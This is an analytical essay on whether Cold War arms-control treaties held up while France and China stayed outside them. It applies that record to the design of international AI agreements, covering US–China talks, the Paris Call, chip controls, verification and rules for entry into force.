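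China helped draft the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and signed it, but has not ratified it. France ratified it in April 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test site. China seems willing to help write such treaties and sign them promptly, but not to be bound by them before the United States is. The committee that drafted the test ban also finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. China helped draft that treaty too, signed it in January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. The US Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, and the United States has never ratified it.

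## Whether the treaties worked without France and China

All six treaties entered into force before France or China had become a party. Whether they worked is harder to judge, because members can break a treaty that is in force, or keep to it while an outsider does what it bans.

| Treaty | Full months from opening to entry into force | Known or suspected breaches by members | Banned activity by outsiders |
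|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 2 | Leaks from underground tests; possibly one atmospheric test in 1979 | 69 French and Chinese atmospheric tests |
| Outer Space | 8 | None known | None known |
| NPT | 20 | Secret weapons programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Bombs in India, Pakistan, South Africa and almost certainly Israel; reported Chinese help to Pakistan |
| Seabed | 15 | None known | None known |
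| Biological Weapons | 35 | A large Soviet programme | An Iraqi programme before Iraq ratified in 1991 |
| ENMOD | 16 | None known | None known |

The last column lists French or Chinese conduct for only two of the six treaties, and members did some of the worst damage. The Soviet Union helped draft the biological convention, became one of its depositaries and then ran a large secret weapons programme that violated it, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A French or Chinese signature would probably not have prevented this.

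### Entry into force and compliance

The Seabed Treaty needed 22 ratifications, including those of its three depositaries, and took effect on 18 May 1972. The test ban needed ratification by only its three original parties and took effect on 10 October 1963. By about 1980 it had some 110 parties, according to the United Nations' *Cessation of Nuclear-Weapon tests*. Entry into force is the weakest measure of success, because the drafters chose thresholds they could expect to reach.

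No government, inside or outside the Seabed Treaty, is known to have placed a nuclear weapon on the seabed beyond the coastal zone. But this may be weak evidence of the treaty's influence. According to FAS, the United States argued during the negotiations that nobody would break the ban just to install one or two weapons. Missile submarines could already hide nuclear weapons under the sea and, unlike fixed launchers, move them. Governments probably complied because they did not want fixed launchers on the seabed.

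The test ban offers better evidence of compliance, because its members had been doing what it banned. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions*, a table in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists no atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain from 1964 onwards. However, their underground tests sometimes leaked debris across borders, which the treaty also forbade. Washington and Moscow each complained about the other's leaks, but neither left the treaty over them.

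There may also have been one serious violation of the 1963 treaty. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. No government has officially called it a test, but the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* cites strong evidence that it was one, probably carried out by Israel with South African help. Both countries were parties to the treaty, so an atmospheric test by them would have broken it.

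### The tests after 1963

France exploded 46 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1966 and 1974, and China exploded 23 between 1964 and 1980. These 69 tests were about 13 per cent of the atmospheric tests listed in the SIPRI table. By the third measure, whether the banned activity stopped everywhere, the treaty failed for 17 years.

France and China tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but on a much smaller scale than the United States and the Soviet Union had before it. The two superpowers carried out 117 atmospheric tests in 1962 alone, while France and China together never exceeded ten in a year after 1963. These counts are only a rough guide to fallout, since one hydrogen bomb can release more than dozens of small devices, and France and China both tested hydrogen bombs. Still, the countries responsible for nearly all atmospheric tests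 before 1963 joined the treaty and stopped testing in the atmosphere.

The superpowers might have stopped testing in the atmosphere without a treaty, but their previous attempt did not last. They and Britain had observed an informal moratorium from November 1958. France, which had made no such commitment, tested four times in the atmosphere during it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded 58 devices in the atmosphere before the end of the year. Soviet officials cited the French tests among their reasons, though the crisis over Berlin probably mattered more. France and China carried out far more tests after 1963, yet no member used them as grounds for leaving the treaty.

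One likely reason is that the members could go on testing underground, as the United States and the Soviet Union did 1,177 times from 1964 until they stopped in the early 1990s. This supports the French view that the treaty was not disarmament. In 1972, Klein judged that none of the treaties concluded since 1963 had helped to slow the arms race, citing a UN report that world military spending had risen from 120 to 200 billion dollars in ten years. That is a fair complaint about what the superpowers chose to ban, but it does not show that the French and Chinese absences did harm, because the treaties would have allowed the same spending even if both countries had signed.

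The test ban was also meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Bargaining for test ban treaties*, a chapter applying bargaining theory to the negotiations, describes it as the earliest specific international arrangement to restrict that spread, at least indirectly. The absence of France and China seriously weakened the treaty in this role. Kennedy had wanted above all to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, but the treaty did not do either.

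### Whether the absences kept others out of the NPT

France and China could have weakened the NPT by example. Other governments could more easily justify refusing the treaty if two nuclear powers called it fraudulent or discriminatory.

West Germany and Japan had the most reason to follow France and China in staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but both joined. West Germany was the main target of Soviet policy and had a nuclear-armed neighbour, France, outside the treaty. Japan had a nuclear-armed neighbour outside it too, China. Both signed before the treaty entered into force in March 1970, though West Germany did not ratify it until 1975 and Japan until 1976. They hesitated for several reasons, including the inspection of their civil nuclear industries, and a French or Chinese signature would not have removed those reasons.

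India is the hardest case because it objected to the treaty's discrimination much as France did, and it feared the Chinese bomb. But China could have joined as a recognised nuclear-weapon state and kept its weapons, so its signature would not have removed the threat. Pakistan stayed out largely because India did, and Israel stayed out for reasons to do with the Middle East.

The years after France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 offer a rough test of whether their absence had kept other countries out. If it had, some of those countries should have followed. Algeria, Argentina and Chile joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, but Argentina and Brazil had already ended their nuclear rivalry and agreed to inspect each other's plants. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

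*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, a 2025 research review, sorts the usual explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. French and Chinese membership might have strengthened international pressure and global norms, but it would have done little for India's security. And if Coe and Vaynman are right that joint superpower pressure made most states comply, the treaty did not depend much on the example set by France and China.

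Neither country campaigned very effectively against these treaties. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that powerful states that prefer the status quo should discourage others from ratifying. China tried this with Pakistan over the test ban in 1963. Pakistan still signed that August but did not ratify until 1988. France told its European partners that it did not wish to influence them on the NPT.

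The absence of France and China probably did more harm by leaving them free to export nuclear technology than by setting an example for other countries. Because China had not joined the treaty, it broke no obligation when it agreed to build Algeria a reactor without safeguards or when it gave Pakistan the help that Khan described.

### A worked example

Some purely illustrative numbers can show the contrast between the seabed and testing. Suppose two powers draft a pact. Each gains 10 if the other holds back from some weapon or test, and loses 6 if it holds back itself. Each therefore ends up with 4 if both comply and 0 if neither does. If only one complies, it ends up with −6 and the other with 10.

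If a third power has not joined and carries on with the banned activity, it causes each drafter a loss, *L*. The pact is then worth 4 − *L* to each drafter, so it benefits them only while *L* is below 4.

*L* has to mean the extra loss that a drafter suffers because the pact restricts it. That covers any ground that France or China gained on the members while the members held back. Fallout from French tests does not count, because it reached other countries whether or not the United States was testing too. It was a reason to want France in the treaty, but not a reason for the United States to leave.

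The pact also becomes fragile well before *L* reaches 4. Each drafter is tempted to cheat and collect 10 for a year. Suppose cheating ends the pact for good, so both get 0 afterwards. If each year counts for a fraction *w* of the year before, lasting compliance is worth (4 − *L*) / (1 − *w*). A drafter will comply only if this is at least 10, which requires *w* to be at least (6 + *L*) / 10.

| Loss from the outsider, *L* | Yearly value of the pact to each drafter | Least weight on the following year |
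|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | The pact cannot hold |
| 5 | −1 | The pact is worse than none |

The Seabed Treaty belongs at the top of the table, with *L* at or near zero, because France had no known wish to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor and China could not yet do so. The 10 and the 6 were probably close to zero too, since the drafters had little use for such weapons either. France's abstention did not endanger the treaty, partly because the treaty brought the drafters little benefit.

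For the test ban, *L* falls somewhere between 0 and 4. French and Chinese tests did improve their weapons, but the superpowers had a long lead and could keep improving their own weapons by testing underground. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, similarly argues that China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out of later agreements such as SALT, but their forces were too small to encroach on the American and Soviet limits. The best evidence that *L* stayed below 4 is that any member could have left the test ban on three months' notice, and none of the three original parties did.

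It also matters which state stays out. *Multilateral Arms Races* models three states in which a military advance by any one threatens the other two. That was roughly true of China by the late 1960s but less true of France, an American ally whose bomb worried Soviet leaders more than American ones. The loss *L* can also grow. If an outsider starts far behind and adds 1 to *L* every year, a pact that is worth having in the first year is worth nothing in the fourth.

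### What the research on participation adds

The same numbers help explain why an outsider may prefer to stay out. Suppose the third power has the same payoffs as the drafters: it gains 10 from each other power that holds back and loses 6 by holding back itself. It then gets 20 − 6, or 14, inside the pact and 20 outside it. The drafters could threaten to scrap the pact unless it joins, but it has no reason to believe them, because each drafter would lose the 4 it still gains from the pact.

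This is a small case of the problem that Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, analyzes for any number of countries. He allows only threats that the remaining members, acting together, would want to carry out. Under that condition, he proves that full cooperation among all the world's countries can survive only when the total gains from it are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed". The Seabed Treaty fits this description well.

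Oddly, the harm an absentee can do makes the drafters' threat to scrap the pact believable. If *L* were 5, carrying on without the third power would leave each drafter 1 worse off than giving up the pact, so they would rather give it up. The third power would then choose between 14 inside and 0 outside, and it would join. Where the harm is small, as it was for the test ban's members, the treaty survives the absence but gives the absentee little reason to join.

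Barrett assumes that all countries are alike, which is a serious limitation here. France wanted a hydrogen bomb, so giving up atmospheric tests would have been a far greater sacrifice for it than for states that already had one. It was not simply benefiting from other countries' restraint. If the third power would lose enough by joining, it stays out even when its absence would wreck the pact.

*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000), an article on shared resources such as fisheries and the ozone layer, distinguishes compliance with a treaty from participation in it. Customary international law obliges states to keep the treaties they join, but nothing obliges them to join. A good compliance record may therefore show only that the states likely to break a treaty never joined it. The test ban is a fair example, since its three main members did not test in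 the atmosphere, and France and China, which still needed atmospheric tests, did not sign.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, make the related argument that members' good compliance with a shallow treaty proves little, just as a school orchestra can make few mistakes by choosing easy pieces. A deep treaty, in their terms, makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would have. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

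They find little depth in most Cold War arms control. For example, the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze land-based launchers at existing levels and let both sides add missiles on submarines. The Seabed Treaty was shallower still. The test ban is harder to classify, because going from 117 atmospheric tests in a year to none was a real change, but the members could move their programmes underground. For France and China, the ban would have been much deeper. A treaty can require much less change from the states that draft it than from a newcomer, which is close to what the French meant by discrimination.

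*On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a statistical study of more than 200 environmental agreements, finds very little support for the idea that more demanding treaties attract fewer members. Those agreements rarely affect a state's main weapons, so the finding may not apply to nuclear testing. Still, it is a reason not to infer a general rule from six treaties.

In *Ruling the World*, the American political scientist Lloyd Gruber explains why states sometimes join arrangements that leave them worse off. He argues that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can proceed without the others and still benefit. Gruber (2009) adds in the chapter *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* that these states can sometimes remove the old status quo from the available choices. The others then join because being left out would be worse still. His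 main case in the chapter is European monetary union, where a country that stayed out could not return to the earlier monetary arrangements.

The superpowers had only half of the power Gruber describes. They could and did go ahead without France and China, but they could not take away the option of carrying on as before. France could test in the Pacific after 1963 much as it had before, and the Seabed Treaty changed nothing for a state outside it. The NPT came closer to Gruber's description by 1991, when exporters had tightened their rules and a conference was about to decide the treaty's future. That may be part of why France and China eventually joined the NPT but never joined the 1963 test ban.

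### Letting absentees block a treaty

The 1996 test ban, by contrast, takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states all took part in the negotiations or related work in Geneva and had nuclear power reactors or research reactors. The list includes China, as well as India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and any one of them can keep the treaty out of force indefinitely.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because it still lacks ratification by nine of the states that must ratify it. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified, so the treaty would have entered into force years ago if it only required a certain number of ratifications. It would still not be in force under the rules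 of the 1963 test ban or the NPT, because both required the United States to ratify.

There was a reasonable case for the stricter rule. A complete ban bars its members from testing underground too, so an outsider that keeps testing may gain more ground on them. In the worked example, this corresponds to a larger *L*. If *L* is above 4, the members are right to insist that the outsider join first. But the rule helps only if the named states would rather have the treaty than no treaty. India did not want to be bound, so requiring its ratification let it block the treaty and gave it no reason to ratify.

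Research on climate treaties suggests that such conditions do little to change states' decisions. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, also made its limits binding only after a large group of states had ratified. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concludes that this did little to alter their behaviour. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate research, notes that most agreements end up with more members than the minimum. Once a treaty has passed that minimum, it stays in force whether or not another state joins, so the minimum cannot be what makes that state join. The Seabed Treaty, for example, needed 22 countries and has 87 participants, according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*.

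A minimum number of parties can still help governments that are willing to join but unsure of each other. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats it as a remedy for this uncertainty. The threshold assures a government that it will not be bound almost alone. It does nothing about a state that is determined to stay out, and if the treaty requires specific states to join, any one of them can block it by refusing.

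Blocking the 1996 treaty has done real but limited harm so far. Its monitoring stations operate, but nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. The Arms Control Association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, records ten tests since the treaty opened for signature: two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea, the last in September 2017. None of the three had signed. By the third measure, the treaty has a better record than the 1963 treaty had in its first 17 years, although much of the difference is surely due to the end of the Cold War and the five main powers having completed their test programmes.

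The 1963 negotiators had handled the risk from outsiders differently. Their treaty took effect at once, so an absentee could not delay it, and a member could leave if events endangered its supreme interests. The members could therefore start with *L* below 4 and reconsider if French or Chinese testing became a serious threat.

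## What the record implies for AI agreements that leave out a major power

An AI agreement could leave out a major power in two ways. The United States and China could settle the terms between themselves and then ask everyone else to follow them, as Washington and Moscow did with the six treaties, or other countries could write rules that the United States, China or both decline to sign. The French and Chinese record is a fairly good guide to the first case but a poor guide to the second, because the strongest power would be outside the agreement, which did not happen with any of the six treaties.

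### Talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping began discussing AI regularly in 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits Trump's visit to Beijing in May with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". After they met again in September, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

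*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's almost identical announcement still used "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate against security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

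The most definite result came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

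AI agreements are at an early stage by Cold War standards, and third countries have no treaty to sign or refuse yet. The situation resembles July 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold talks on environmental warfare. They tabled identical drafts thirteen months later.

China now takes part in the kind of talks it used to denounce. In 1971 it refused to discuss nuclear disarmament behind the backs of countries without nuclear weapons, but its AI dialogue with the United States excludes all other countries. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry still maintained in June 2026 that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries". The dialogue is consistent with that statement while the two governments discuss only their own emergencies, but it would contradict it if they started drafting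 rules for third countries.

China may also be more willing to negotiate where it is nearly level with the United States. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

### Agreements without one or both of them

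France left its seat in Geneva empty for almost 17 years, and it is now the host of an AI declaration that the strongest powers have not signed. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is dated 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

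The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training. They support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. The text sets no deadlines and no limits on what anyone may build. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

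Six days later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American initiative on AI supply chains called Pax Silica. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, names the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to cooperate on protecting chips, critical minerals, energy, ports and data networks, and to rely less on any single supplier, largely to reduce their dependence on China.

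Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, was harsher, accusing the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

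This resembles China's old charge of collusion, but in 1963 the Americans and the Soviets at least said that they wanted every country to sign the test ban. The San Francisco Declaration is meant to work without China, so China's absence does not show that the declaration has failed. The closest Cold War parallel is the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries, because nobody expected the Soviet Union to join it.

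Washington has also considered making other governments choose between its framework and China's. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft State Department letter to some 35 partners, which warned that joining China's rival framework would probably exclude them from the American one and that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, pressed their clients to join the same treaty, the NPT.

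The United Nations wants a single arrangement that includes every country. On 23 November its secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had rejected global regulation.

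### The argument for drafting first

Someone who had read only the dates of accession might draw this lesson from the Cold War:

1. States that are left out of the drafting stay out for years.
2. Some of them keep to the rules anyway.
3. Many join once the forum is open to them and their own weapons programme is complete.
4. So the leading powers can draft first and invite the others later.

The first premise is true of China and mostly true of France, but it suggests the wrong cause for their abstention. India signed the 1963 test ban without having helped to draft it, and France refused the seat it could have had in Geneva. These governments usually cared more about what they would have to give up under a treaty than about who had written it. A government that wants to build powerful AI will not give it up just because it was consulted on the agreement.

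Whether a country follows the rules of a treaty it hasn't joined depends on what those rules forbid. France kept to the Seabed Treaty from the start, but kept to the Partial Test Ban Treaty only after its last atmospheric test. Proposed AI rules also differ in what they forbid, so a major power that stays out of an agreement might follow some of them from the start and others only later.

| Possible rule | Would an outsider want to break it? | Nearest Cold War case | Harm if one capable state stays out |
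|---|---|---|---|
| Humans must approve major military actions | Seldom, unless a rival gains from faster decisions | Seabed Treaty | Small at first |
| States must report serious AI incidents | Sometimes, to avoid embarrassment | Consultation under the Seabed Treaty | Small |
| Developers must test models before release | Sometimes, to save time | Safeguards on nuclear exports | Moderate |
| Nobody may publish the weights of very dangerous models | Yes, if publishing wins users | The NPT's ban on helping others | Large |
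| Nobody may train models above a set limit | Yes, strongly | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Large |

These entries are judgements, and the first could change quickly. A government that accepts a requirement for human approval today might drop it if an adversary's automated forces were winning battles. The seabed ban never faced that kind of pressure, because submarines were already a better way to keep nuclear weapons underwater.

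The third premise is the weakest when applied to AI. A nuclear test programme can finish, as France's and China's did before they signed the 1996 test ban. AI development has no similar end point, because each model helps developers build the next, and a follower that reaches today's frontier will still be behind the leaders. Governments may finish narrower programmes, such as a particular weapon or surveillance system, so the premise could hold for rules about those.

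### Speed and distance

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do a task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) finds that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. If that rate held, time horizons would grow by the following amounts over delays as long as those of the Cold War.

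| Interval in the Cold War record | Length | Doublings at METR's rate | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to leave the 1963 test ban | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Joint seabed draft to Assembly vote | 14 months | 3.9 | 15-fold |
| France joins the Outer Space Treaty | 3½ years | 12 | Over 3,000-fold |
| France joins the biological convention | 12 years | 40 | A trillion-fold |
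| China joins ENMOD | 28 years | 93 | No longer meaningful |

The lower rows are implausible as forecasts, since no such trend continues for decades, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into military power or danger. The second row is more plausible. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If an AI treaty moved from joint draft to vote at the seabed treaty's pace, models could be managing tasks of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by the time of the vote. The drafters would have trouble keeping up with that change even before any absent power had decided whether to join.

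The gap between leaders and followers is also much smaller in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952, China in 1967 and France in 1968. The best Chinese AI models are months behind the best American ones. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in making chips, so the gap could widen if export controls hold. He also said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own.

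What the drafters give up matters even more. The superpowers could tolerate French and Chinese tests because they kept improving their own weapons through underground testing. Members of an AI pact could also tolerate outsiders for a long time if the pact let them keep improving their AI, for example by banning automated nuclear launch while allowing research to continue. A pact to stop training stronger models would prevent that improvement. An outsider one year behind might catch up within a year or so, and the members would then have to decide whether to resume training.

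The pact would stop being worthwhile sooner than the test ban might have. In the earlier example, a pact reached that point once an outsider caused each drafter to lose 4 points a year. A loss that began at half a point a year and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that level in less than eleven months. Losses may not grow as fast as time horizons, but it would be reckless to draft an agreement on the assumption that they won't grow at all.

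These considerations are less worrying if the United States and China are both members. France, South Korea, the Gulf states and others are further behind the United States in AI than China is, so their absence from a US–China pact would pose less risk, at least for a while. If either the United States or China stayed out, the other would face a near equal outside the agreement.

### Open weights, companies and inspection

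France and China did the NPT more harm by what they could export than by the example they set. AI is easier to export. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can use it. The developer does not have to ship equipment, sign a contract or choose a customer, and it cannot take the weights back.

Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. But open release is useful, including for safety research, and France has its own reasons to defend it, since Mistral also publishes weights. In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards and the importance of dealing with it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but the text doesn't settle how to do both.

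The Cold War agreement on nuclear exports is a more encouraging precedent than the treaties. In 1975 the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London to agree on common conditions of sale, including for reprocessing plants. France took part and accepted the resulting guidelines in 1978, fourteen years before it joined the NPT. Similarly, China might accept a shared rule on releasing models that help to make biological weapons while rejecting the rest of a Western text.

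A larger difference is that private companies now build the strongest AI models, whereas in 1963 governments owned the bombs and decided when to test them. Three American developers signed the Paris Call although their government did not. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta.

A company's promise to follow an AI agreement is a little like France's observance of treaties it had not signed, but a company is in a weaker position to make such a promise. Its government can order it to do something else, a competitor that has promised nothing may overtake it, and new owners can change their minds. A government that stays out of an AI agreement but writes its main rules into law, as France did with biological weapons in 1972, would give outsiders more assurance than signatures from chief executives.

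Compliance would be harder to check than it was for some of the six treaties. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from thousands of kilometres away, so members of the test ban could trust one another and also watch France and China. Nobody can yet observe a training run in that way, though large runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways states could check compliance with rules on AI development and use involving thousands of these chips. Some rely on the chips themselves or on devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblowers. Most of the technology needs further development and testing.

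The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. If the United States and China signed a similar agreement on AI, each would have more to fear from the other's cheating than from anything France might do outside it.

### Why the two leaders might go first

The best argument for a pact between the leaders is that they can act in time. After years of broader talks on a test ban, three governments agreed on a text in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963, and the treaty took effect that October. The United States and China have most of the computing power and nearly all the strongest models, so a limit that both accepted would cover most of the immediate danger. Inspections would also need to cover only two countries at first.

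The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The coalition would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit some kinds of research. The institute concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

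The leaders would also have a power that the superpowers of 1963 lacked. The United States and its partners control much of the supply of advanced chips, so they can leave a country that stays outside an agreement worse off than it was before. On 16 November the US Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it feared the chips would reach China.

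Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China called the rule economic coercion. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. Control over chips can clearly put pressure on countries, but partners treated the same as suspects may wonder what they gained by signing.

France, India and Brazil could also object to a US–China pact, as countries objected to the treaties of the 1960s, on the grounds that the two leaders were preserving their own advantage in the name of safety. The objection would have some merit if the pact limited training. It did little to weaken the 1960s treaties, because the countries that raised it could not undo what the superpowers had agreed. It could weaken an AI pact more if France, India or Brazil released a strong model to the public.

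### Why others might belong at the table from the start

One argument for including more governments in the drafting is that some of them control parts of the chip supply. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea much of the memory, and Japan many of the materials. An agreement that works by tracking chips needs these governments' cooperation from the first day, whereas keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed did not require Malta's, even though Malta had first raised the subject.

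A second argument for asking for objections early is that it might save more time than it takes. If the leaders drafted alone and the others took even as long to join as France took to join the Outer Space Treaty, the technology would have changed long before the rules covered everyone. Sharing the draft seabed treaty sooner would easily have prevented Indonesia's complaint in 1970 that it saw the text only when the General Assembly met.

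Several proposals start from this broader position. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization open to all countries, and Xi repeated the call for shared rules and technical standards a year later. In September 2025 scientists and former heads of government launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They asked states to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, but states had not done so by the beginning of December 2026.

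China's proposal would give it more influence over standards than the American coalition would, and its 1963 plan similarly demanded more of other countries than of China. That is a reason to read the terms carefully, but the United States also wrote Pax Silica to serve its own interests.

The record gives only limited support to the broad approach, since India helped negotiate the 1996 test ban and then refused to sign it. The Geneva conference that produced the text has not completed a treaty since, because any member can block one. Guterres wants a universal framework within a year, which would be much faster than anything the conference managed. That might be possible if the framework contained little more than the Paris Call.

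The leading AI powers should probably agree first on dangers that only they can create, such as automated decisions in a war between them. Chip suppliers need to be part of any agreement to limit training. Rules on testing and incident reporting can begin with whichever countries are willing, since a country loses little by following them while others do not.

### When the strongest power is the absentee

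Other treaties give some indication of how a coalition fares without the leading power. All five nuclear powers eventually joined a protocol that Latin American states had written for them, which required little of them. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires its members to give them up entirely, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines had a mixed result. The United States never joined but mostly followed it for many years. It then supplied such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European members decided to leave the ban in 2025 because they feared Russia.

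The Paris Call is closest to the first of these. It requires very little of the absentees, so it can survive without the United States, as the Seabed Treaty could without France. But the six treaties at least bound the states with the most weapons, while the Paris Call does not bind the two governments with the most capable developers, although some of those developers have made promises of their own.

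A coalition of middle powers could demand more. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that such countries could start on their own and use to deter states stronger than themselves. The Dutch and Japanese positions in the chip industry make this more plausible. However, Japan and the United Kingdom, which signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration, depend on American protection. It is hard to imagine either withholding supplies from the United States to make it accept a limit on AI.

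### Design choices

The simplest lesson is to rotate the chair of the negotiating body. France and China took their seats in Geneva soon after the joint American-Soviet chairmanship ended, though neither acceded to the old treaties quickly. The leading powers give up little by rotating the chair, and doing so removes an excuse for staying out. The United States and China could keep their incident channel bilateral and send any text meant for other countries to a body that neither of them chairs.

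A forum for negotiating AI agreements should not need unanimity. When India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. An AI forum's rules could provide from the start for a similar vote when a member blocks a text.

Conditions for entry into force should depend on how much harm an absent country could do. A rule on AI in military decisions could take effect with two ratifications, as the 1963 test ban did with three. A limit on AI training would need at least the United States and China, and perhaps the main chip suppliers, because one country outside the agreement with nearly equal capabilities could undermine it. Requiring 44 named states to ratify, as the 1996 test ban treaty did, would let governments that prefer no agreement block it, and would use up time that the members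 of an AI agreement do not have.

States can safely join an AI agreement quickly only if they can leave it easily. The test ban treaty's three months' notice for withdrawal seems about right for AI, since three months is less than one doubling time on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The NPT's first review came after five years, which would be far too late for AI. An AI agreement would need its technical limits reviewed every few months, preferably by a standing group that could change them without a new treaty.

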